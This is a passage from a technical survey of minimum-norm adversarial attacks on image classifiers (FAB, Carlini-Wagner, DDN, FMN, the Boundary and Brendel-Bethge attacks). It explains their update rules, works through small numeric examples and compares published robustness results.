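The margin removed is again piecewise linear in λ. In the example, the slope is 3² + 4² = 25 until the first pixel reaches its limit at λ = 0.05/3 = 0.0167, where the step has removed 0.417 of the margin. The slope is then 16, so λ must grow by another 0.583/16 = 0.0365, to 0.0531, to remove the remaining 0.583. The second pixel's change is then 4 × 0.0531 = 0.2125, as before.

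*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives this solution and its counterparts for L1 and L∞. As with rescaling, the slowest step is sorting the points at which pixels reach the limits of their allowed range, which takes time proportional to n log n. The table applies the three rules to the example.

| Norm | Rule | Step | Size | Size without the pixel range |
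|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Move along w, stopping each pixel at its limit | (0.05, 0.2125) | 0.218 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | Move every pixel by the same amount, or to its limit | (0.05, 0.2125) | 0.2125 | 0.143 |
| L1 | Move the pixel with the largest weight to its limit, then the next | (0, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The L2 and L∞ steps coincide only because a single pixel still has room.

There may also be no valid image on the plane. In the example, moving both pixels to their upper limits reduces the margin by 0.15 + 2 = 2.15, which would not be enough if the margin were 3.

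Hein and Andriushchenko used the projection in an attack that linearises the network only once, at the clean image. Because the real boundary is curved, they ran a binary search over the margin that the step had to remove until the resulting image lay on the real boundary. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), accounting for the pixel range raised the certified lower bounds on the distance to the boundary by 20% on average.

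### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, combined this projection with a correction for DeepFool's drift. Their attack, FAB, linearises the gaps at the current point x_t and picks the nearest plane, as DeepFool does. It then projects two points onto that plane within the pixel range: the current point x_t and the clean image x. If P is the projection, the two steps are

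d_t = P(x_t) − x_t and d = P(x) − x.

The next point is a weighted average of the two results:

x_{t+1} = clip((1 − α)(x_t + ηd_t) + α(x + ηd)).

Because η is slightly above 1, both steps overshoot the plane, which helps the attack cross the real boundary. Croce and Hein set η to 1.05 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 1.3 for larger photographs. The outer clip is necessary because overshooting can move the image outside the pixel range. If the plane lies entirely outside that range, P returns the corner of the range closest to the plane.

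The weight α sets the strength of the pull towards the clean image:

α = min(‖d_t‖_p/(‖d_t‖_p + ‖d‖_p), α_max),

where α_max is 0.1 or, for the larger photographs, 0.05. The plane approximates the boundary around x_t, so it is less reliable for the clean image, which is usually further away. When x_t is already close to the plane, d_t is short, α is small and the attack stays near x_t. With α = 0, no overshoot and no pixel range, the update would be DeepFool's.

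DeepFool stops at its first success, whereas FAB records the misclassified image if it is the closest so far, then steps back towards the clean image, keeping 90% of the perturbation. This usually returns the search to the correctly classified side, close to the boundary, and the next iteration crosses at a slightly different place. In the curved example, without a pixel range, FAB first succeeds after two iterations, with a perturbation of length 0.115, and the next three iterations succeed with lengths of 0.106, 0.101 and 0.098. FAB approaches the minimum of 0.0933 more slowly than SuperDeepFool here because at most a tenth of each update comes from the clean image's projection.

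FAB can still choose a plane that isn't the closest, because it ranks the rival classes by distances that ignore the pixel range. For the image (0.95, 0.5), the plane with w = (3, 4) is 0.2 away if the range is ignored and 0.218 away if it is enforced. A rival plane that the second pixel alone could reach with a change of 0.21 would be closer within the range, but FAB would not choose it. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks* solves the same problem in certification with little computation. The pixel range can only increase a distance, so one can take the planes in order of their distances without the range, compute each exact distance, and stop once the smallest exact distance is below the next plane's distance without the range.

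### Final search, restarts and targets

After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between the clean image and the best misclassified image for the point where the margin is zero. It assumes that the margin changes linearly along the line, tests the predicted crossing, and replaces the end on the same side of the boundary with the tested point. In the example, the clean image has a margin of 1.1, and the misclassified image, at a distance of 0.098, has a margin of −0.0146. The predicted crossing is 1.1/1.1146 = 98.7% of the way to the misclassified image. The margin there is still 0.0025, so this point replaces the clean image as one end of the search. Three tests take three forward passes and remove the overshoot, but they cannot change the direction of the perturbation.

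The first run starts at the clean image. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from the clean image is half the size of the best perturbation so far, or half a preset budget if there is none. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so a run of 100 iterations takes about 300 passes. The projection takes much less time than the passes unless the network is very shallow.

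Counting one backward pass understates FAB's computation, because FAB needs a gradient for every class. For an ImageNet photograph and 1,000 classes, that is about 150 million numbers per iteration. Croce and Hein therefore added a version that targets one class per run and needs only the gradient of a single logit gap. The first run targets the wrong class with the highest logit at the clean image, the next run the second highest, and so on. A run succeeds if it causes any misclassification, even into a class other than the target. With about nine targets, this version was almost always stronger than the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always weaker on MNIST. AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

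### When the plane is a poor guide

All these attacks assume that the boundary is nearly flat over the distance of a step. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify this by citing earlier findings that decision boundaries have low average curvature near images. Their own measurements give less support for the assumption in the direction where the gradient changes fastest. They divided that rate of change by the gradient's length, and the result averaged 74 for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. If the rate held over a distance of 0.09, their median distance for such a network, the gradient could change by more than six times its own length. For a network trained on SuperDeepFool's images, the ratio was only 1.7, but the median distance was about 1.0, so the gradient could still change by more than its own length.

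A single linearisation is therefore not enough, even for tiny perturbations. In the curved example, SuperDeepFool and FAB both come close to the minimum by recomputing the plane near the boundary, which suggests that the problem is manageable.

The attacks also assume that the gradient indicates a direction in which the boundary lies, and repetition may not help if it doesn't. Consider the margin

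m = 0.3 + 20(a − 0.1)² − 10b².

The boundary is a curve that comes within 0.191 of the clean image. At the clean image, the gradient points only along a, because the derivative with respect to b is zero at b = 0. Changing a alone cannot bring the margin below 0.3. DeepFool moves to a = 0.125, then to −0.188, then to −0.018, and never changes b. FAB also changes only a, because both of its projections move along the gradient. It never reaches its backward step, because it finds no adversarial example to improve on.

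DeepFool succeeds on this example with a random start. From (0, 0.1), its steps lead to (0.08, 0.14) and then to (0.091, 0.177), which is misclassified and only 4% further from the clean image than the nearest boundary point. Restarts can therefore help FAB find a misclassified point as well as refine its result, but only if enough starting points have a useful gradient.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) found misleading gradients in real networks. On models that mask their gradients, the loss along the gradient direction rose sharply near the image and then fell quickly, so a plane fitted at the clean image would place the boundary far too close. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM images with a budget of 16/255, classified 77% of images correctly under FGSM at 8/255 but none under PGD with 25 steps. PGD succeeded because it recomputes the gradient at each step, and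 the gradients away from the clean image were accurate enough for the attack to work.

### FAB's original experiments

Croce and Hein tested FAB on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. For each dataset they attacked three models: one trained normally, one trained against L∞ perturbations and one trained against L2 perturbations. They used five perturbation budgets per norm. FAB ran for 100 iterations per start and PGD usually for 150, which gave them equal numbers of passes through the network. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, averaged over the six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

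| Norm and models | DeepFool | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, all six | 58.8 | 46.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| L2, all six | 56.1 | 44.9 | 36.4 | 35.6 |
| L2, without the L∞-trained MNIST model | 49.2 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| L1, all six | not tested | 49.5 | 33.3 | 29.5 |
| L1, without the L∞-trained MNIST model | not tested | 43.8 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

Much of FAB's lead in L2 and L1 comes from one model, the L∞-trained MNIST network. At an L2 budget of 1.5, PGD left 77.0% of images correctly classified on that network and FAB left 12.2%. Without that model, FAB's lead over PGD in L2 shrinks from 9.4 points to 3.4. In L1, its lead over EAD, an attack designed for that norm, shrinks from 6.3 points to 0.5.

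PGD was also weaker than it could have been. Croce and Hein tuned its step size but ran it on cross-entropy, which is usually a weaker loss for PGD than the logit differences that FAB uses. In L1, PGD used the sparse steps of SLIDE, which *Mind the Box* later improved on. These experiments therefore do not show how much of FAB's advantage comes from following the boundary.

On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in L∞ (26.9% against 27.8%) and L2 (31.8% against 33.2%), but FAB was stronger in L1 (38.1% against 40.6%).

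FAB's clearer advantage was speed, because one run covers every budget. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five budgets, FAB with ten starts took about 20 minutes, while PGD with 100 starts took almost nine hours in L∞ or L2. PGD would have saved some time by skipping images already misclassified at a smaller budget, but Croce and Hein expected FAB to remain much faster.

They also compared FAB with variants closer to DeepFool, using L∞ attacks on the L∞-trained MNIST model. Adding the pull towards the clean image improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. Removing the pull while keeping the backward step weakened the attack, both with one start and with 100.

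FAB follows the same path when all logits are multiplied by a constant, because the gap and its gradient change by the same factor and the distance to the plane stays the same. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence at 8/255, where PGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered robust accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without rescaling.

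Croce and Hein conclude that FAB is resistant to gradient masking. Their evidence supports this for gradients that are too small but still representable in floating point, not for gradients that point the wrong way. On the same L∞-trained MNIST model where FAB did well in L2, it did worse than PGD in L∞. At a budget of 0.325, it left 81.3% of images correctly classified even with 100 starts, compared with 64.7% for PGD.

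## Attacks that adjust the size of the perturbation around the boundary

A minimum-norm attack must find a perturbation that causes an error but is also small, and these two goals conflict. DeepFool and FAB address both at once by computing the nearest point on a plane. The attacks in this section take ordinary gradient steps and control the perturbation's size with either a weight that balances the two goals or a radius that shrinks and grows around the decision boundary.

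### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner combined the two goals into a single quantity. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f is positive until the attack succeeds and zero afterwards, and the constant c sets how much success matters relative to size. In an untargeted attack, f is the margin or zero, whichever is larger. For a target class t, the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of t replaces the margin.

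A flat boundary illustrates the effect of c. Suppose the margin is 1 and falls by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.2 away. After the attack moves a distance s towards the boundary, the quantity it minimises is s² + c(1 − 5s), which is smallest at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack settles at a distance of 0.1, halfway to the boundary. When c is 0.08 or more, the minimum lies on the boundary.

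The smallest sufficient c is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the rate at which the margin falls. It therefore varies from image to image, and becomes ten times smaller if all logits are multiplied by ten. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* and found that the best values of c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models trained on attacked images often needed larger values, as expected from the formula when the boundary is farther away.

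In the flat example, a c that is too large does no harm if the minimisation is perfect. In a real network, it makes the first gradient steps reduce f as fast as possible but do little to keep the perturbation small, so the search can end at a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of the cases they tested, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they found for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

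They also compared seven versions of f and preferred the logit difference. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from a clean image to an adversarial one, so one value of c works for the whole path. The target's probability barely changes near the clean image and then rises steeply, so one version of f based on it needed an average c of about a million to get started, which made later steps far too greedy.

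### Keeping the image valid with tanh

To enforce the pixel range, Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel value by a function of a new variable w_i:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w_i gives a valid pixel value, and the attack can search over w without limits. A pixel value of 0.8 corresponds to w = 0.69. Raising w by 1 brings the pixel to 0.967, and raising it by 1 again brings it to 0.995.

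The table compares this with two alternatives. The perturbation sizes are average L2 norms on MNIST for random target classes, with the logit difference as f.

| Method | Possible problem | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the image after every step | Disturbs optimisers that carry over part of earlier steps | 3.41 |
| Clip inside f | A pixel pushed past its limit has a zero gradient and may stay there | 4.11 |
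| Use tanh | Pixels close to 0 or 1 respond slowly to changes in w | 3.47 |

Clipping after every step worked as well as tanh in this test. The tanh formula makes pixels near 0 or 1 respond slowly to changes in w. A small change in w moves a mid-grey pixel about 25 times as far as it moves a pixel at 0.99. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the formula very slightly.

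### Why the search takes so many queries

To find c, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps. That makes 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes per image, whereas AttackBench allows 2,000 queries. In 92% of runs, the optimiser came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps, so much of the computation refines a result that is already close. Rony and colleagues used nine rounds and stopped runs that no longer improved, but the attack still averaged about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST.

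The L∞ version needs a different penalty because the L∞ size depends only on the largest change. A gradient step that reduces this change doesn't limit the second largest, which may then become the largest. To stop the two from alternating, Carlini and Wagner penalise each change by how far it exceeds a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and lower it by 10% whenever all changes are below it, so reaching 8/255 takes 33 reductions.

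Their L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least to reducing f, resets that pixel to its clean value, and excludes it from later runs. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed by changing only the remaining pixels.

### Decoupling direction and norm

Rony and colleagues eliminated the constant c. Their attack, DDN, uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and sets its L2 length with a separate rule. Each iteration works as follows:

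1. Scale the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to length α and add it to the current perturbation.
2. Multiply the radius by 1 − γ if the current image already causes an error, or by 1 + γ if it does not.
3. Rescale the new perturbation to exactly this radius, then clip the image to the pixel range.

The radius starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error.

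If the boundary is flat and 0.97 away, and the pixel range has no effect, the gradient always points straight at the boundary and only the radius changes.

| Step | Radius | Classifier's answer | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | wrong | −5% |
| 2 | 0.9975 | wrong | −5% |
| 3 | 0.9476 | correct | +5% |
| 4 | 0.9950 | wrong | −5% |
| 5 | 0.9453 | correct | +5% |
| 6 | 0.9925 | wrong | −5% |

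A reduction followed by an enlargement multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is 0.25% smaller than the previous one. By step 24, the attack has found one of length 0.9704, less than 0.05% above the minimum. The radius still changes by about 5% at each step, but this does not affect the result, because the attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

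Rony and colleagues chose 5% to suit runs of 100 steps. They round the image to 256 levels at every step, so the smallest possible perturbation changes one value by 1/255. A hundred reductions of 5% shrink the radius from 1 to 0.0059, which is just about small enough for a single-level change.

Starting the radius at 1 wastes steps when the boundary is much closer. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, DDN's median perturbation was 0.13, and shrinking the radius that far takes 40 steps. DDN still needs far less computation than the Carlini and Wagner attack. On MNIST, its average perturbation after 100 gradient computations was within 5% of the Carlini and Wagner attack's after about 54,000.

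### Fast minimum-norm

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the moving radius to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Their attack, FMN, uses the margin m instead of cross-entropy and estimates its own starting radius. It chooses the radius ε_k for step k by one of three rules, depending on the previous image x_{k−1} and its perturbation δ_{k−1}:

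- **No error found so far:** ε_k = ‖δ_{k−1}‖_p + m(x_{k−1})/‖∇m(x_{k−1})‖_q.
- **Correct now, but an earlier image caused an error:** ε_k = (1 + γ_k)·ε_{k−1}.
- **Error now:** ε_k = min((1 − γ_k)·ε_{k−1}, ‖δ*‖_p), where δ* is the smallest successful perturbation so far.

The first rule adds the distance to a flat boundary to the perturbation's current size. The other two work like DDN's, except that γ_k decays along a cosine curve from γ_0 to γ_K over K steps:

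γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

With γ_0 = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, the adjustment is 2.5% halfway through the run and 0.13% nine tenths of the way through. The radius therefore settles instead of continuing to change by 5% until the end.

FMN then moves the perturbation by a step of L2 length α_k in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, projects it onto the norm ball of radius ε_k and clips the image. The step size α_k decays along the same kind of curve. For L1, FMN projects with the sorting method of Duchi and colleagues. For L0, it keeps the ε_k largest changes and sets the others to zero. Unlike DDN, FMN does not stretch a perturbation that is shorter than the radius. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant stretching would hinder the search in norms other than L2, especially those that favour sparse perturbations.

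The curved example where DeepFool went wrong shows how these rules work together. Its margin is m = 1.1 − 10a − 2b + 100ab, and the nearest boundary point is 0.0933 away in L2. The table uses a step size of 1 and an adjustment of 5%, both of which hardly decay during the first few steps of a long run.

| Step | Radius | Perturbation (a, b) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1079 | (0.106, 0.021) | 0.22 |
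| 2 | 0.1271 | (0.094, −0.086) | −0.47 |
| 3 | 0.1207 | (0.110, −0.049) | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.1089 | (0.097, −0.049) | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.0934 | (0.084, −0.040) | −0.002 |
| 9 | 0.0887 | (0.081, −0.037) | 0.07 |

Step 1 is identical to DeepFool's. At step 2, the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign. Because the step is about eight times as long as the radius, the projected perturbation points almost entirely along the new gradient, and the earlier mistake in direction has little effect. The radius then shrinks, and the attack finds a perturbation of length 0.0934, compared with DeepFool's 0.119. Landing this close to the minimum after eight steps is partly luck. With reductions of 5%, the last successful perturbation could have been up to about 5% too long, and the later, smaller adjustments would have had to remove the excess.

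### A minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD normally needs a separate run for each budget. Scionis and colleagues built a version for L1, L2 and L∞ that searches for a small perturbation in a single run. It starts with a radius equal to the estimated distance to the boundary, which it calculates as FMN does, by treating the boundary as flat and using the dual norm of the gradient. When the classifier mislabels the image, the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far. Otherwise, it expands. The rate of change again decays along a cosine curve.

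Auto-PGD's step size starts at twice the budget, so it would no longer fit if the radius changed. A step suited to a radius of 0.1 would be far too long for one of 0.01. Scionis and colleagues therefore multiply the step size by ε_{t+1}/ε_t whenever the radius changes from ε_t to ε_{t+1}. If the radius falls from 0.10 to 0.08, a step of 0.20 becomes 0.16 and can still cross the norm ball.

At each checkpoint, the attack still halves the step size if progress has stalled, but it then returns to its best adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss. A high loss is a poor guide here because it usually comes from a large perturbation that puts the image well inside the wrong class. The L1 version keeps the sparse steps and exact projection of *Mind the Box*, and its checkpoints still depend on how many values the perturbation changes.

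### Adjusting the trade-off during the run

An attack can also avoid the search over c by correcting the constant as it runs. In the flat example with a margin of 1, suppose c starts at 0.04 and the attack adds 0.05 times the remaining margin to it after each minimisation. The constant then rises to 0.065, 0.074 and 0.078, approaching the required 0.08. If the attack overshoots the boundary, the margin is negative and c falls. A constant of this kind is called a multiplier in optimisation theory.

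*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced ALMA, which is based on a classical method that combines a Lagrange multiplier with an extra penalty for violating the constraint. That method completes a minimisation before each update of the multiplier, which took too much computation for attacks. ALMA updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step, smooths the multiplier with a moving average and adapts the learning rate to the distance measure. It works for L1, L2 and measures designed to reflect how people see images, such as the colour difference CIEDE2000.

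Primal-dual methods also update both quantities in turn, changing the perturbation to lower the combined objective and the multiplier to raise it. Scionis and colleagues use two such attacks, PDGD for L2 and PDPGD, where the extra P stands for "proximal", for all four norms. A proximal step moves to a point close to the proposed perturbation but with a smaller norm. In L1, this is soft thresholding with a given λ. In L0, it is hard thresholding, which keeps large changes and removes small ones, so a threshold of 0.3 turns (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) into (0.9, 0.5, 0). To get sparser perturbations in L0, Scionis and colleagues replaced hard thresholding with the proximal step for an L2/3 penalty, a smoother approximation of the number of changed values.

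σ-zero is an attack for L0 alone, where the main difficulty is that a count has no useful gradient. Changing a pixel by 0.01 or by 0.5 adds 1 to the count either way, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. A smooth substitute, such as the sum of δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ) for a small positive σ, solves this problem. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The slope is about a thousand times steeper at 0.01 than at 0.5, so minimising the sum pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. A smaller σ brings the sum closer to the true count but confines the useful gradient to even smaller changes.

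### What needs tuning

The attacks that use a moving radius still have settings to choose.

| Attack | Main settings | Pixel range | Until the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | c for each image, learning rate | tanh | search raises c |
| DDN | starting radius, γ, step size | rescale, then clip | radius grows by 5% per step |
| FMN | initial γ and step size | project onto the norm ball, then clip | radius follows the flat-boundary estimate |
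| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD | number of iterations | exact joint projection in L1, otherwise as in Auto-PGD | radius expands |

Pintor and colleagues compared tuning an attack's settings for each image with using the same settings for the whole dataset. On an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, the shared settings raised the median L2 size of the perturbation from 0.67 to 0.86 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, from 0.64 to 0.66 for DDN and from 0.61 to 0.67 for FMN. These figures overstate the benefit of tuning, because the per-image results came from 10 to 16 runs on each image, and keeping the best of that many runs can give a smaller perturbation even if the settings are no better.

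*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) automates the tuning of FMN for each classifier. It makes the loss, the optimiser and the rule for reducing the step size interchangeable. For each combination, it runs the attack with a few initial settings and fits a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size for untried settings. It then tries settings that look promising or whose predictions are still uncertain. *HO-FMN* also replaces FMN's L2 step with the best direction for each norm, such as the sign of the gradient for L∞. The original L∞ version needed initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000 because an L2 step spread over many pixels changes each one only slightly.

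### How clipping affects the radius

DDN and FMN both clip after setting the perturbation's length, so it can end up shorter than the radius. In the earlier rescaling example, clipping shortens a perturbation with a radius of 0.5 to a length of 0.365. If the clipped perturbation causes an error, DDN reduces the radius to 0.475 and may take several more steps with radii larger than 0.365. Under its third rule, FMN compares the radius with the actual length and immediately lowers the radius to 0.365.

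Both attacks measure the perturbation after clipping, so the sizes they report are correct. For the L1 norm, however, FMN still projects and then clips, an approximation that *Mind the Box* replaced with an exact projection.

### When the search never crosses the boundary

Adjusting the radius helps only after the attack has found a misclassified example. Until then, DDN enlarges the radius by 5% per step. After 83 failures in a row, the radius exceeds 55.4, the largest possible L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images. If DDN still fails, the problem is the direction of the perturbation, which a larger radius cannot fix.

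FMN's first rule depends on the size of the gradient as well as its direction. If the margin falls steeply near the image but soon levels off, the estimated distance to the boundary is too short and the radius grows slowly. If the gradient is almost zero, the estimate is so large that the radius hardly limits the search. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions may explain why FMN found slightly larger perturbations than some other attacks on two robust MNIST models. Mura and colleagues dropped the estimate and started with an infinite radius, so only the pixel range limits the perturbation until the first misclassification. In their preliminary tests, the estimate saved queries early on but made little difference to the final result.

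The penalty attack has a similar weakness. If no value of c produces an error, the L0 and L∞ versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack stop once c exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10¹⁰. How a study counts such failures can change its results. Carlini and Wagner average only over successes, so an attack that fails on the hardest images can appear to find smaller perturbations. When computing the median, Rony and colleagues count a failure as the distance to a uniform grey image, while Pintor and colleagues count it as infinite.

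None of the radius rules would solve the earlier example with the margin 0.3 + 20(a − 0.1)² − 10b². DDN and FMN would change only a, as DeepFool and FAB do. Carlini and Wagner recommend starting from several random points close to the image, which can avoid this failure.

FMN can also start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as a photograph of another class. It first runs a ten-step binary search between this image and the original to get close to the boundary. In the example, starting from (0, 0.3) leads to a boundary point near (0, 0.224), which is 17% farther from the original than the nearest boundary point. The gradient there has components along both a and b, so the attack can reduce the perturbation further.

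## Attacks that follow the boundary from the misclassified side

Most gradient attacks start at or near the clean image and search for the decision boundary from there. An attack can also start from an image that the classifier already misclassifies, however different it looks, and move along the boundary towards the clean image. This kind of attack has a successful perturbation from the start and only needs to shrink it.

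### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this approach with an attack that uses no gradients. Their Boundary Attack is decision-based, so it needs only the predicted class. For an untargeted attack, it draws every pixel value at random until the classifier gives a wrong answer. For a targeted attack, it starts from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. Each step then works as follows:

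1. Draw a random vector and scale it to a small fraction s of the current distance to the clean image.
2. Add it to the current image, then move the result onto the sphere around the clean image that passes through the current image. This sideways step changes the direction of the perturbation but not its length.
3. Query the classifier. If it now gives the right answer, discard the step.
4. Otherwise, move towards the clean image by a small fraction t of the distance and query again. Keep the new image if the classifier still gets it wrong.

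Suppose the clean image is (0.2, 0.2) and the classifier errs whenever the two pixels add up to more than 1. The current image is (0.1, 0.9), which is on the boundary and 0.707 from the clean image. With s = 0.1, only two sideways steps are possible in two dimensions. One leads to (0.031, 0.887), which the classifier classifies correctly, so the attack discards it. The other leads to (0.170, 0.906), which is still misclassified. Moving 5% closer to the clean image from there gives (0.172, 0.871), which is also misclassified and is 0.672 from the clean image.

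The attack adjusts the sideways step size, s, according to how many sideways steps stay on the misclassified side. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half should. When the share is much lower, the boundary curves too much for the current step size, and the attack reduces s. When the share is close to half or higher, the attack increases s. It adjusts the inward step size, t, in the same way, using the success rate of inward steps. Near the end, almost any inward step crosses the boundary, so t shrinks towards zero and the attack stops. Foolbox starts s and t at 0.01, multiplies or divides them by 1.5, and stops when t falls below one ten-millionth or after 25,000 steps.

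The attack needs so little information that it also works on models that outsiders can use but not inspect. Brendel and colleagues ran it against two online services from the company Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the name that each service returned. Most of the perturbations were larger than those for ImageNet models, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

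### Why random steps are slow

On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image. On the same model, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini and Wagner attack needed about 16,000 of each. A backward pass returns one number for every pixel value, while each Boundary Attack query shows only whether one image is misclassified.

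A rough calculation for a flat boundary shows how the attack uses its queries. Let h be the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, and let the current image lie on the boundary at distance D from the original image. The current perturbation consists of a necessary part of length h, perpendicular to the boundary, and an unnecessary part of length L = √(D² − h²), parallel to it.

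A sideways step helps if it turns the perturbation towards the direction of the shortest one. In n dimensions, a random step typically has only 1/√n of its length in that direction. The rest moves the image around the sphere, whose curvature carries it back towards the boundary. For a draw that has a useful part of 1/√n, the two effects leave room for an inward step of about

t = s·(L/h)/√n − s²/2.

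This is largest for s = (L/h)/√n, which gives t = L²/(2h²n). About one draw in six is at least this good.

If D is 1.41 times h, L equals h and each successful step shortens the perturbation by only 1/(2n) of its length, or about one part in 300,000 for an ImageNet photograph. Shrinking the perturbation from 1.41 to 1.1 times the minimum would take about a million draws. Shrinking it from 100 to 10 times the minimum would take only about 10,000, because L is then much larger than h. This fits Brendel and colleagues' observation that the attack soon reached almost invisible perturbations and used most of its queries on the last improvements.

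### Replacing random steps with gradients

The Brendel–Bethge attack, as it is usually called, was introduced by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. It follows the decision boundary, as the Boundary Attack does, but is a white-box attack because it computes each step from the gradient. In L2, it came close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries, each with one forward and one backward pass.

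The starting image can be random noise, a real image from another class or the output of another attack. In their experiments, Brendel and colleagues looked at the dataset images that the model assigned to a different class, or to the target class in a targeted attack, and started from the one closest to the clean image in L2 distance.

A binary search of at most ten steps then looks for the boundary between the clean image and the starting image. Ten halvings narrow the crossing to about a thousandth of the original distance. The code in Brendel (2019), *BrendelBethge attacks*, stops this search early once the two competing logits differ by less than 10%. It also adapts the path between the images to the norm. For L2, it blends the two images in varying proportions. For L∞, it moves every pixel towards the starting image by at most an amount that the search varies. For L1, it soft-thresholds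 the difference between the images, so small differences disappear first.

Starting from the boundary, the attack repeatedly computes the margin's gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary at the current image, and then solves a small optimisation problem to find the best step.

### The step problem

Let x be the clean image, x̃ the current image and d = x − x̃ the vector from the current image to the clean one. From here until the end of the worked examples, δ stands for a single step, not the whole perturbation. If b is the gradient of the margin m at x̃, the attack solves

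minimise ‖d − δ‖_p subject to

- **Pixel range:** −x̃_i ≤ δ_i ≤ 1 − x̃_i for every pixel value i.
- **Boundary plane:** b·δ = −m(x̃).
- **Trust region:** ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

The attack chooses the step to minimise the distance that remains afterwards. The trust region always uses L2, whichever norm the attack minimises. The paper's version of the last condition limits the step's squared length rather than its length, which only changes the meaning of r.

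The second condition follows from the linear approximation m(x̃ + δ) ≈ m(x̃) + b·δ, which is zero when b·δ = −m(x̃). The paper omits the minus sign, which must be a slip, since it defines the margin as positive for correctly classified images. In the two-pixel example, the margin is m = 1 − x₁ − x₂ and b = (−1, −1). At the misclassified image (0.1, 0.96), the margin is −0.06, and the shortest step that satisfies the correct condition is (−0.03, −0.03), which lands on the boundary. The paper's condition would give a step of (0.03, 0.03), which leads away from the boundary and doubles the margin to −0.12. Brendel's code uses the negative of the margin, as the derivation requires.

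The code also changes the plane in two ways. It aims slightly to the misclassified side of the plane, removing 90% of the margin when the current image is misclassified and 110% when it is not. It smooths the gradient over time by combining 20% of the new gradient with 80% of the previous average. Brendel and colleagues describe the trust region as the attack's only setting, but the margin adjustment and the smoothing weight are settings too, with fixed default values.

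Croce and Hein point out that FAB uses a similar plane and also tracks the boundary. But FAB normally approaches the boundary from the clean image and steps back after each success. The Brendel–Bethge attack stays at the boundary and chooses the reachable point on the plane that is closest to the clean image.

### Two unknown numbers in L2

For an ImageNet photograph, the step has 150,528 unknown entries. In L2, the problem reduces to finding two numbers. Give the trust region a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and the plane a multiplier 2μ, and add both conditions to the squared distance:

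‖d − δ‖₂² + λ(‖δ‖₂² − r²) + 2μ(b·δ + m(x̃)).

For fixed λ and μ, this is a sum with a separate term for each pixel value. The part that depends on δ_i is

(δ_i − d_i)² + λδ_i² + 2μb_iδ_i,

which is a parabola. Its derivative is zero when (1 + λ)δ_i = d_i − μb_i. Within the pixel limits, the parabola is lowest at the permitted value nearest to that point, so

δ_i = clip((d_i − μb_i)/(1 + λ), −x̃_i, 1 − x̃_i).

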